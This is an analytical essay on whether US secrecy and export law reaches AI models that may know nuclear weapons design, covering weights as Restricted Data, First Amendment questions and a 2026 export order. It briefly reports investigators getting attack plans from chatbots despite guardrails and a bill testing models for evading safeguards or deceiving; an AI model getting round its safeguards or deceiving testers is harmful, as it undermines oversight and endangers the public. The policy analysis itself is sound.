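The Dutch government did have a legal tool in export controls. It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science*, because European rules on goods and technology with military uses covered the information. He applied under protest in April 2012 and received the licence within days. Erasmus challenged the requirement in court, arguing that the work was exempt as basic research. A Dutch court ruled for the government in 2013, holding that the exemption did not cover work with a practical aim. In 2015 an appeals court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, which left open whether the exemption applied.

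An export licence requirement can be a prior restraint, like a secrecy order, because an author who needs a licence cannot lawfully publish abroad without it. The Dutch case is closer to the born-secret rule than any American restriction on biology, because the paper's subject triggered the requirement without an official having to classify it. European scientists could still discuss the work with colleagues at home without a licence, which the Atomic Energy Act, as the government reads it, would not allow.

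### Grants and data since 2025

Since then, the US government has mostly attached conditions to research money. In 2012 it began requiring reviews of federally funded experiments with certain dangerous pathogens. From 2014 to 2017 it stopped funding some studies that could make flu and related viruses more dangerous.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an order that ended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. These experiments make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. The order also suspended federal funding for such research in the United States until the White House wrote a new policy, but the White House missed its 120-day deadline. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

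The order restricts which experiments the government pays for and leaves scientists free to discuss what they already know. Because it works mainly through funding, it largely doesn't cover private companies that pay for their own experiments. It required officials to draw up a strategy for similar research done without federal money and to propose legislation wherever they lacked the authority to control that research.

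Controls on biological data depend on who receives the data. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts transfers of large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia and four other countries. For human genetic data, the threshold is more than 100 people. The same month, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, stopped letting institutions in those countries use its restricted databases. Both measures concern data on Americans' genes and health. Neither makes the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses secret, and scientists have long deposited these in public databases.

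A born-secret rule is a context-independent control, meaning that it applies to information regardless of who holds it or what it is for. The Justice Department's rule, by contrast, depends on the recipient, so an American hospital can share a genetic database with a British university but not with a Chinese one. That makes it much easier to reconcile with medical research, but it offers much less protection if the information is dangerous in anyone's hands, because one recipient can publish it or pass it on. Some biosecurity researchers have therefore proposed restricting access to the most hazardous data on how viruses behave, and some AI developers filter hazardous text from training data.

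### Why Congress did not write another born-secret law

In 1946 the government had a near-monopoly on nuclear knowledge, so Congress could make secrecy the default without restricting a large community of private researchers. By the time officials worried about cryptography and biology, universities and companies were already working openly in those fields. A born-secret law would have stopped researchers who were used to publishing from doing so, and it would have restricted Americans while their foreign colleagues kept publishing.

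Sensitive knowledge is also harder to define in cryptography and biology. Restricted Data is a broad category, but most people can recognise a fact about nuclear weapons. A rule covering "all data concerning" codes would include much of number theory and computer science, and one for pathogens would include much of medicine. Inman wanted to control only a central core of cryptographic information, but he could not define it publicly without hinting at the secrets it contained.

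Openness also helps defenders in both fields. Cryptographers trust a code because many people have tried and failed to break it, and public health officials need to know which changes in a virus to watch for. Publishing a bomb design, by contrast, does not help a city survive the bomb. The case for permanent secrecy is therefore weaker in cryptography and biology, but a short delay while defenders prepare could still be justified, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic now practise.

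Politics and timing also mattered. Congress wrote the 1946 Act during a spy scare, within a year of Hiroshima. Inman asked for his powers in peacetime and could not show his evidence. Within a few months the government was struggling to defend its existing rule against *The Progressive*, which weakened the case for a second one. And because the government funded so much research, it could usually get some of what it wanted by changing grant terms.

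Not all of these conditions still hold for cryptography. Three American companies now appear to do much of the most sensitive work, mostly without government grants, and they can keep their results to themselves. The field now looks a little more like the nuclear project of 1946 than the university departments of 1978. A statute would be easier to enforce against three companies than against every mathematician in the country, but it might be unnecessary, because the companies have already stopped when asked. The House committee foresaw this route in 1980, when it warned that if Congress waited, cryptographic information might become born classified "by regulation or by agreement".

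## Does the Act already cover an AI model that knows nuclear weapons design?

The NSA had to ask AI companies to pause their code-breaking research because no statute made the results secret. The Atomic Energy Act does make nuclear weapons design secret, and its definition covers "all data" on the subject, whoever produces it. A large AI model is trained on a great deal of published nuclear physics and might combine it into something the government considers secret. No court has decided whether the Act applies to such a model, and there is no public sign that the government has tried to use it on one. When officials restricted two of Anthropic's closed models in June 2026, they relied on export controls, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*.

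Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton University argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the Act may well apply. They write that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb "may well be communicating restricted data", even if it assembled the instructions from public sources. The weights themselves might be born secret if the public can extract the information from them. If the developer can stop the model from revealing the information, perhaps only the outputs would be secret. They also say the Secretary of Energy could subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model.

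They see a "high chance" of liability for outputs built from public sources, which seems too confident. They rely on the *Progressive* case, a preliminary ruling that no appeals court reviewed, and repeat the unconfirmed story that the government classified John Aristotle Phillips's term paper. A secret appearing in an output is also not enough for a crime, because section 2274 requires that a person or company communicate it with hostile intent or "reason to believe". The strength of their argument therefore depends on who controls the model and what that person knows.

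### A closed model that refuses

Suppose a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers and the model refuses every question about weapon design. Nobody outside the company has learned anything, so there is no disclosure to punish, whatever the developer's state of mind. The legal status of the weights file is still an open question.

The definition of Restricted Data has no exception for data that are hard to reach, so it offers little support for Zhang and Henderson's suggestion that a working filter might keep the weights from being born secret. A weapon drawing in a locked safe is still Restricted Data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable blocks certain risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos allows more of them for vetted customers. If a company did the same with nuclear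 questions, then under their suggestion the same file would be born secret in one product but not in the other. It makes more sense to treat a filter as evidence about disclosure than as a change to what the file contains.

The developer's better argument is that weights are numbers that determine how a model predicts text, not "data concerning" weapons. Nobody can read a bomb design in those numbers, which the model also uses to produce recipes and tax advice. The Energy Department's Part 1045 rules separate information from the medium that holds it, and a developer could argue that weights are at most a medium.

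But an encrypted copy of a weapon design is unreadable too, and it would surely count. Section 2274 also helps the government because it covers anything from a "document" to an "instrument" that is "involving or incorporating Restricted Data". The government would have to prove that the file incorporates some Restricted Data, not that the file itself is Restricted Data. That wording undermines Zhang and Henderson's idea that perhaps only the weights "attributable to the nuclear information" would be secret. A model usually spreads a fact over many weights that are also used for other things, so there is usually no separate part to keep secret.

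The refusing model is also a slightly artificial case, because developers keep versions that do not refuse. Anthropic's card describes a "helpful-only" version, without safeguards, that testers question to learn what the model can do. If that version produced restricted information for an employee without a clearance, the company might have disclosed it. But the government would have almost no case under section 2274, because the employee is trying to prevent harm.

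### A closed model that someone tricks

Safeguards on AI models sometimes fail. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the models' guardrails. An attack plan need not contain any Restricted Data, but a method of getting past the guardrails on one dangerous subject may work on another.

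The model cannot commit the offence, because the Act applies to people and organisations. The government would argue that the company communicated the secret, since its servers wrote and sent the answer. The company would argue that it had forbidden the answer, and that the owner of a locked safe does not disclose its contents to a burglar who breaks in. The comparison is imperfect, because the model, unlike a safe, writes the document that is taken. Still, a company that took reasonable care to prevent an answer has a good claim that it did not "communicate" it in any ordinary sense.

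The user's legal position is clearer. Getting a secret from a model might count as acquiring Restricted Data, but section 2275 punishes that only if the user has hostile intent. A hobbyist who then posts the answer online has communicated it, and is in much the same legal position as the student with library books.

The Act requires reason to believe that the particular data "will be utilized" to cause harm. Zhang and Henderson think a developer's own warnings could supply that reason. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to models that pose real risks in areas including nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson read Judge Warren as having assumed that the editors had reason to believe this once he found their article dangerous. But Warren also found that officials had warned the editors directly about that article, and a forecast about future models is much vaguer.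 A developer whose model is tricked into revealing particular data usually does not know that the answer exists.

The number of users makes the question harder. Suppose 100 million people use a model and one in ten million is hostile and able to get past the safeguards. The developer can expect ten such users but cannot identify them. A prosecutor could argue that this expectation meets the Act's "reason to believe" standard. Courts have been reluctant to reason this way. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the Islamic State used their services. That case concerned a different law, but the developer's lawyers would cite it. A court should also hesitate to treat published warnings as guilty knowledge, because the companies most open about risk would then be the easiest to prosecute.

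### An open-weight release

A developer that releases the weights gives the whole file to anyone who wants it, so there is little doubt about who transmits it. Most of what happens afterwards falls outside the Act, because a downloader who questions the model on a home computer communicates with nobody else. The government would therefore have to base its case on the release. A downloader can also remove the safeguards by training the model further. Zhang and Henderson consider open-weight models the most urgent problem, since nobody can take back a released model with Restricted Data in it.

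Whether the file incorporates Restricted Data depends on how the model produces its answer. Its training data might have included a restricted fact, perhaps from a leaked document or from an accurate guess, never declassified, on a website. If the model can repeat the fact, the weights resemble a compressed archive, and the government's argument is fairly strong. Alternatively, the model might have learned only ordinary physics and engineering, but well enough to work out the fact when asked. The weights then don't contain the fact and are more like a well-trained physicist, whom nobody would call Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson write that the weights may be secret "from the moment the information was encoded in the model", which fits a memorised fact but not the ability to work one out. In practice, one answer can draw on both memory and reasoning, and a developer may be unable to tell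 which it has seen.

If the fact was in the training data, it was probably already on the internet, and the developer would argue that releasing the model reveals nothing new. The government would answer, as it did in 1979, that picking out the right fact from many wrong ones is valuable. But a model's answers mix truth and error, and a foreign scientist cannot easily tell them apart. Suing over one model would show foreign scientists which model to ask, much as the 1979 lawsuit pointed them to Morland's article.

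The developer's state of mind depends largely on what officials have told it. Without a warning, a developer that publishes a general-purpose model for researchers and businesses has little reason to believe that anyone will use a particular nuclear fact against the United States. A developer that had been warned would be in a much worse position, especially if it was a federal contractor, because section 2277 binds contractors without requiring the government to show any prospect of harm. Several leading AI developers have worked for federal agencies. In September 2026 the Defense Department was preparing to move its classified work off Anthropic's models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), but section 2277 also binds former contractors.

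The small fine under section 2277 would hardly deter an AI company, but the section also gives the government grounds for an injunction. Against a contractor, the government could ask a judge to stop a release without proving the "reason to believe" that was so contentious in *The Progressive*. It would still have to prove that the file incorporates Restricted Data, and the First Amendment questions would remain. The order would also be harder to limit than the one against the magazine, whose editors could have printed Morland's article without its secret passages. Because a model has no passages to cut, a developer would have to retrain it and hope that the knowledge was gone, or keep it private.

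### An agent that works it out

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, searching for sources and running calculations with little supervision. Suppose a user asks one to survey the open literature on a question in weapons physics, and it returns a correct conclusion that no single paper contains. The government would very likely consider that conclusion secret. It treated the Nth Country Experiment's design as secret, and Warren accepted that a synthesis could be secret.

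Whether the Act covers the weights is a separate question. The agent could have found every relevant fact in the papers, so a search of the weights for nuclear secrets might find nothing. The Act's definition covers "data", and an ability to reason about physics is not data about weapons, even if, as the government could argue, that ability is what makes the weights dangerous. If it were data, every model good enough at physics would be born secret, along with anything else it could do. Zhang and Henderson expected the problem to grow as models approached the level of an undergraduate like Phillips. Models have since passed that level, so this reading would now cover a large part of the industry.

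Whether anyone has communicated Restricted Data depends on how a court describes the agent. If it is the user's tool, like a calculator, the user has worked something out and told nobody, which is no crime. If it is a service the company provides, the company's computers created Restricted Data and sent it to a customer without a clearance. Calling it a tool seems more natural when the user chose the question and knew where it might lead. It fits less well if the user wanted help with a fusion reactor and the agent's work led into weapons physics. In that case nobody would have had the "reason to believe" needed for an offence, so nobody would have committed one. But the user's files and the company's logs would contain a new secret, perhaps without anyone knowing.

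Zhang and Henderson want the government to test agents as well as open-weight models, partly because it is unclear when such a synthesis becomes secret. They also doubt whether restricting information is the right tool. They suggest that if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps focus on later steps towards a weapon.

A court could avoid many of these questions by holding that Congress never gave the Energy Department power over general-purpose software. Mark and Scher argue that agencies would need new legislation before they could license the release of AI models, partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear words from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. Their argument concerns dangerous AI in general, but it also applies here. In 1946 and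 1954 the senators were thinking about laboratories and reactors, but their words, read literally, might let one department control the release of a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

The government could answer that Congress itself wrote "all data," so no agency has stretched the statute's wording, and that courts routinely apply old statutes to new inventions. This argument is fairly strong for a file that reliably reproduces a secret drawing, but much weaker for a general model that might work out a secret if prompted in the right way.

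### What is left for the states

Zhang and Henderson also think the Act could displace some state AI laws. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have made developers of large models liable for mass casualties from, among other things, nuclear weapons. Under the doctrine of field pre-emption, federal regulation of a subject can be so complete that states may not regulate it at all, even with rules that match the federal ones. Zhang and Henderson suggest that nuclear information may already be such a field, partly because the Act has no savings clause, a provision that preserves state law.

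The Act appears to leave states some room to regulate AI models that know nuclear weapons design. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2021, states may regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation, although the drafters were thinking of nuclear materials and plants. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants on economic grounds, while holding that their safety was a federal matter. A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, it held that federal law did not bar punitive damages under state law against a company whose plutonium had contaminated a worker. A state law that makes AI developers pay after a catastrophe looks more like the law in that case than like a state secrecy rule. A state would have a much weaker claim to decide which facts about weapon design a model may reveal.

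Anthropic's system card lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, a 2025 law, among the rules the company follows. That law mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with nuclear weapons, and it lets them redact details to protect national security. The Atomic Energy Act would therefore override little of it.

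### Testing for secrets one may not know

To comply with the Act, a developer must find out whether its model contains restricted information, and it cannot do this alone. Its staff can ask the model questions, but only someone who already knows the secret can tell whether the answers are correct. The people who know it have clearances and may not confirm it to anyone without one. If an uncleared physicist at the company worked out the correct answers to grade the test, those answers would themselves be born secret. Even a score could be sensitive, because foreign governments could learn from a published report that a model had answered nine of ten restricted questions correctly and was therefore worth questioning.

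One response is to test only related public knowledge, as OpenAI did for its o1 model in 2024, using "unclassified but potentially sensitive information". Nine specialists in nuclear and radiological subjects questioned a version that had not been trained to refuse requests. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote questions for two further tests, and the released model scored 70% on one of them. Such a score measures a model's specialist knowledge, but it is only indirect evidence of whether the model knows secrets. A model could score well without knowing any, and could also produce one that none of the testers recognised.

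Companies can also employ people with clearances. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* describes an agreement that covers work on securing nuclear weapons and gives a role to OpenAI researchers with clearances. Cleared employees can learn what information the model contains, but they may not explain it to the uncleared colleagues who train the model. At most, they could tell those colleagues to keep the model away from a subject.

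Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile. Starting in April 2024, the agency's specialists tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed no frontier model had operated in a top secret environment before. Testing there solves the grading problem, because the graders know the answers and the answers stay inside the secure system. But the developer may learn very little about its own model.

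The agency found a partial way around this. According to Anthropic, after a year of testing it gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear power, medicine or policy. The list was written at a classification level that let the agency share it with the company's staff. They used it to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. Secrecy and users' privacy kept the two sides from sharing their most useful evidence, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts that Anthropic generated from the agency's examples, and the agency checked the labels.

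Like the no-cost contracts of the 1960s, this arrangement lets everyone avoid deciding whether the Act covers the company's work. But if the company later releases the weights, having consulted officials makes it harder for the company to claim ignorance, as it did for *The Progressive*. The law therefore gives cautious companies a reason not to test their models, although Anthropic evidently judged that the benefits of testing outweighed this risk.

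### How good is the classifier?

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. Together, these figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so probably only about 85 were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, zero false alarms is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%.

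That uncertainty matters because real attempts to get weapons help are rare. In a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms. If the same traffic included 100 real attempts, the classifier would catch about 95 of them, and a reviewer would have to find those among the 10,000 false alarms.

Anthropic saw false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real Claude conversations. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, recognised these conversations as harmless. Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but those testers used deliberately alarming prompts, and someone with a real weapons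 project would presumably be more careful.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the industry, calls the effort security theatre. According to the institute's summary, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a good reason to doubt that Claude can recite secret documents, but it is less convincing about what a model could work out for itself, since the Livermore physicists had no secret documents either. The classifier also labels conversations by their apparent subject and purpose, so it can catch someone seeking help with a weapon even if every fact in the answer is public, but it cannot show whether a model knows a secret.

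### Who would test the other models?

Anthropic said it would share its method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the agency. This would help companies that run their models on their own servers, but it would do little for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can leave the classifier out.

Public evidence of testing AI models for nuclear risks has not become much clearer since. Anthropic's September 2026 system card has chapters on chemical, biological and cyber risks but none on nuclear weapons. The company may still be testing for nuclear risks in secret, and the Act gives it a good reason not to publish the results. The voluntary federal tests that the White House finalized in August 2026 measure hacking ability, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen,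 2026).

Some members of Congress want AI models to be tested routinely for nuclear risks. A Senate bill would set up a programme at the Department of Energy to assess advanced AI in general (FedScoop, *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*). A narrower House bill, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (ATOMIC Act), would have the NNSA run a nuclear evaluation programme. Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced it on 27 July 2026. Maloy wants the department's laboratories to test models before their public release, according to Deseret News (2026).

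*Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Jacobs's office, describes tests of whether models generate sensitive nuclear information, get around their safeguards or behave deceptively. Developers would have to give the testers secure access and technical information. The department would report to Congress after a year and then annually, for seven years in all, and advise whether further laws were needed. The tests could show which models can generate restricted information, but a court might still have to decide whether their weights are Restricted Data.

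The bill applies only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, which are the companies most able to arrange tests for themselves. Zhang and Henderson were more worried about smaller developers, who have no private channel to the government and may release a capable open-weight model that no one has checked. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a procedure that any developer can use.

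Such a procedure would need cleared specialists, whose main job is looking after nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026 limits the NNSA's spending on AI research. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, an entry in a database of AI laws, outside organisations may use the agency's resources for a lasting national security AI programme only if they pay the full cost and do not interfere with its nuclear work. A small developer checking whether its model held a secret might therefore have to pay for the test, and the agency might not be allowed to tell it the result.

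## Are model weights speech, and how has the US government restricted them?

If the Atomic Energy Act or a new law covered a model's weights, a developer who wanted to publish them would turn to the First Amendment, as *The Progressive* did in 1979. Howard Morland wrote his article for people to read, but a weights file is a list of billions of numbers that nobody reads, so the developer would first have to show that publishing it counts as speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether it does. The nearest precedents are three appeals court rulings on computer code.

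### Three cases about code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper, in two short computer programs and later in plain English instructions. The government classed encryption software as a munition at the time, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish any of the three. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued. In 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose rules counted posting a program on the internet as an export but generally required no licence for the same program printed in a book.

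In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code differs from a recipe because it can run a computer without conveying information to anyone. Fletcher rejected the argument that "even one drop" of this functionality removes First Amendment protection.

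The panel then held that three features made the licensing system an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. No court could review the outcome. The panel did not hold that the government could never restrict Snuffle, and the government had not argued that publication would immediately endanger the country.

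Weights look more like object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, than like source code. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether object code is protected. It wrote "We express no opinion" in footnote 15, because Snuffle involved no object code and neither side had offered evidence about how cryptographers might use it to express ideas. Mark and Scher write that the court found object code unprotected because it instructs machines and not people, but the opinion contains no such finding. Bernstein's victory did extend to object code, because the district court's order covered it and the panel thought it could not separate source code from the rest of the regulations without rewriting them.

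Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought encryption source code was mostly a tool for building an encryption machine and that exporting it was more like conduct than speech. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but acknowledged that Nelson had a point.

The panel's ruling in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* is not binding because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion on 30 September 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government settled before those judges could rule, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Other courts still cite the opinion for its reasoning.

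Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs fell under its export controls. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a licence, but he needed one to export an electronic copy. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court said that judges should consider what the code does when deciding how much regulation to allow, and that the government must show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural". The department had just amended the export rules, so the court sent the case back without applying this test to them.

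Unlike Bernstein's panel opinion, *Junger* is still good law in its region, but its reasoning is easy to attack. Rozenshtein quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who objected that everything is an expressive means of conveying information about itself. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but nobody would call the padlock speech for that reason.

The publisher lost the third case. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two people he met online wrote DeCSS, a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs. Eric Corley, who ran a magazine for hackers, posted it with an article about the affair. Eight film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that bans trafficking in such tools, and after a full trial a judge ordered him not to post the program or knowingly link to it.

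In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech. It reasoned that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English, and that experienced programmers can read object code. It also cited the *Progressive* case as an example of a court applying the First Amendment to technical information. But it upheld the order because the law targeted what DeCSS did, not the information it conveyed. A blueprint "cannot yield any functional result without human comprehension", whereas DeCSS needed only a click. The court therefore treated the law as content-neutral, meaning that it did not depend on the message, and applied intermediate scrutiny, which is more lenient than the strict scrutiny applied to rules about content. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government has to show a substantial interest and avoid restricting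 much more speech than it needs to.

### The file as a machine part

Rozenshtein thinks model weights fall almost entirely outside the First Amendment. He argues that people write source code partly to explain ideas to one another, while weights mostly determine how a machine processes an input. A programmer can read the code for a small model in a minute, but even an expert learns nothing from looking at its weights. He recognises that scientists also publish raw data that nobody can read directly, but replies that people use weights mainly to run a model, not to describe the world.

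He overstates how far the courts agree with him. He describes *Corley* as a case about source code and says courts have avoided treating object code as protected expression. Corley had posted DeCSS as both source and object code, and the Second Circuit's reasoning covered any code that conveys information to a person. The better argument for his side is that weights are much harder to read than object code.

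Mark and Scher also expect courts to leave weights unprotected. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose design has both artistic and functional parts, and liken the weights to functional parts such as the lift shafts. The First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, because engineers write, discuss and teach them as text. *Securing the Weights*, a University of Illinois paper by Trevino and Nikolich (2026), similarly treats the release of weights as conduct.

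Other writers would deny protection to much of what a model produces. Law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), which Mark and Scher cite, that an AI has no speech rights and that its answers are not the speech of its developer or user, since neither chose the words. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison argue more narrowly in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) that the First Amendment does not protect every output of models such as GPT-4 and Claude. If these writers are right, a developer could not easily defend publishing weights by pointing to the text the weights produce.

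### The file as a source of ideas

The argument that the First Amendment protects model weights depends more on the rights of the people who use them than on the weights themselves. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The decision rested on the rights of the recipients, not those of the foreign senders. Barthold (2026) applies this reasoning to AI in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that if Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, it should not matter that the source is a machine.

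Mark and Scher find this the most compelling argument for protecting a model's answers, but they think it goes too far on its own, because a sound doesn't become speech just because someone hears it. They would protect the answers as the speech of the user, who chooses to ask and often passes the answer on. That seems right when someone uses a model to draft a letter to a newspaper, but it is less convincing when an AI agent runs for hours and produces something its user never imagined.

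A right to a model's answers does not automatically include a right to its weights. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a video game just because its object code is not speech, and that a restriction on weights might be unlawful if it kept people from using a model. But he says most people use models through a company's service, so they do not need the weights. This argument was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now, because in June 2026 a government letter led Anthropic to switch off two closed models for all its customers. Nobody could have switched off copies that people had already downloaded.

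Barthold also relies on the developer's own rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as editorial judgement, like a newspaper's. Barthold compares these to a developer's choices about training data, objectives and safeguards. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) draws on the same case. The comparison is a strong argument against a law that tells developers which political opinions their models may express, but a weak one against restrictions on hazardous expertise, because a developer that trains its model to refuse questions about nerve agents can hardly claim that the withheld answers are its editorial message.

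Researchers need the weights to study the inside of a model. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) told the Commerce Department that any policy on open models might need tailoring to satisfy the First Amendment, and it joined the software maker Mozilla in warning that export controls on published weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits restrictions on using open models as well as on publishing them. Publishing weights for research is probably the closest parallel to Bernstein, who published Snuffle to make a scientific point. But Snuffle could not encrypt anything until someone added a missing component, while a weights file is a finished product that most people download to run.

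Even if a court accepted the research argument, it would probably follow *Corley* and allow restrictions aimed at what the file does. The outcome would then depend on which danger the government was trying to prevent. If a model can break into computers by itself, its user needs to understand nothing, so restricting the file is much like restricting DeCSS. If the danger is that the model will explain how to make a weapon, the harm comes only if a person reads the explanation, understands it and acts on it, which is how the Second Circuit distinguished blueprints and recipes from code. A law that restricts weights because of what the answers would teach people is hard to call content-neutral.

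Mark and Scher largely accept this. They think courts might well treat mandatory tests of whether a model gives biological weapons advice as content-based, which would subject the requirement to strict scrutiny. They think it could survive, and cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money and said that a narrowly tailored law need not be "perfectly tailored". A rule confined to a few kinds of mass-casualty weapon would have a reasonable chance of surviving, unlike one covering "all data" on a subject.

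### Bans and licences

Mark and Scher also distinguish between two kinds of prior restraint. Classifying AI research would be a classic one, which has to meet the Pentagon Papers test. A rule that developers need approval before they release a model would be an administrative one. It would not ban anything outright, so they expect courts to accept it if it has four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval;
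- a prompt decision;
- access to a judge;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

If a court considered the rule content-neutral, the government might not need even these.

They add that safety tests look for dangerous conduct, such as deceiving developers or seeking power, and do not suppress opinions. Their example of real censorship is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that changes the subject when a user asks about the Tiananmen Square protests.

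The distinction is useful, but it makes licensing look easier to defend than it is. The rules Bernstein challenged were licensing rules, and the panel struck them down. The list of safeguards comes mainly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Safeguards regulate how a censor decides, but the censor also needs a lawful reason to refuse. Maryland had one for obscene films, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. If weights are protected speech, a vague fear of misuse would not be enough reason for an agency to refuse to license a model. Licensing is therefore much easier to defend than classification only if weights are unprotected or the rule is content-neutral.

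A more practical difference is the evidence available to the government. To classify a research paper, it has to show what will happen if people read it, which Mark and Scher doubt it could yet do for AI research. If it licenses models instead, it can test each one first and show a judge the results.

### The January 2025 export rule

The government has so far restricted weights mainly through export controls. In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule concerned computer chips, but it also required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to much of the world. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations during training, more than almost any model had used at the time. The administration issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, out of a general worry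 that rivals, above all China, would obtain such models.

The rule did not restrict published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this to guarding a factory while its blueprints are online, and argues that the gap is hard to close because the First Amendment protects code. That protection is less settled than the essay suggests, but the exemption let the government avoid a legal fight over it. Ordinary export rules had long exempted publicly available software, but the encryption rules of the 1990s did not, which is how they came to restrict Bernstein.

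On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. No court had reviewed the rule.

### Two models go offline, June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models built on the same technology. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5, a more capable version, went only to selected users because of fears about hacking. That Friday the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular items without creating a general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement also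 covered foreign nationals living in the United States.

Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to be sure it complied with the US order, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they now needed ways to check their users' nationality.

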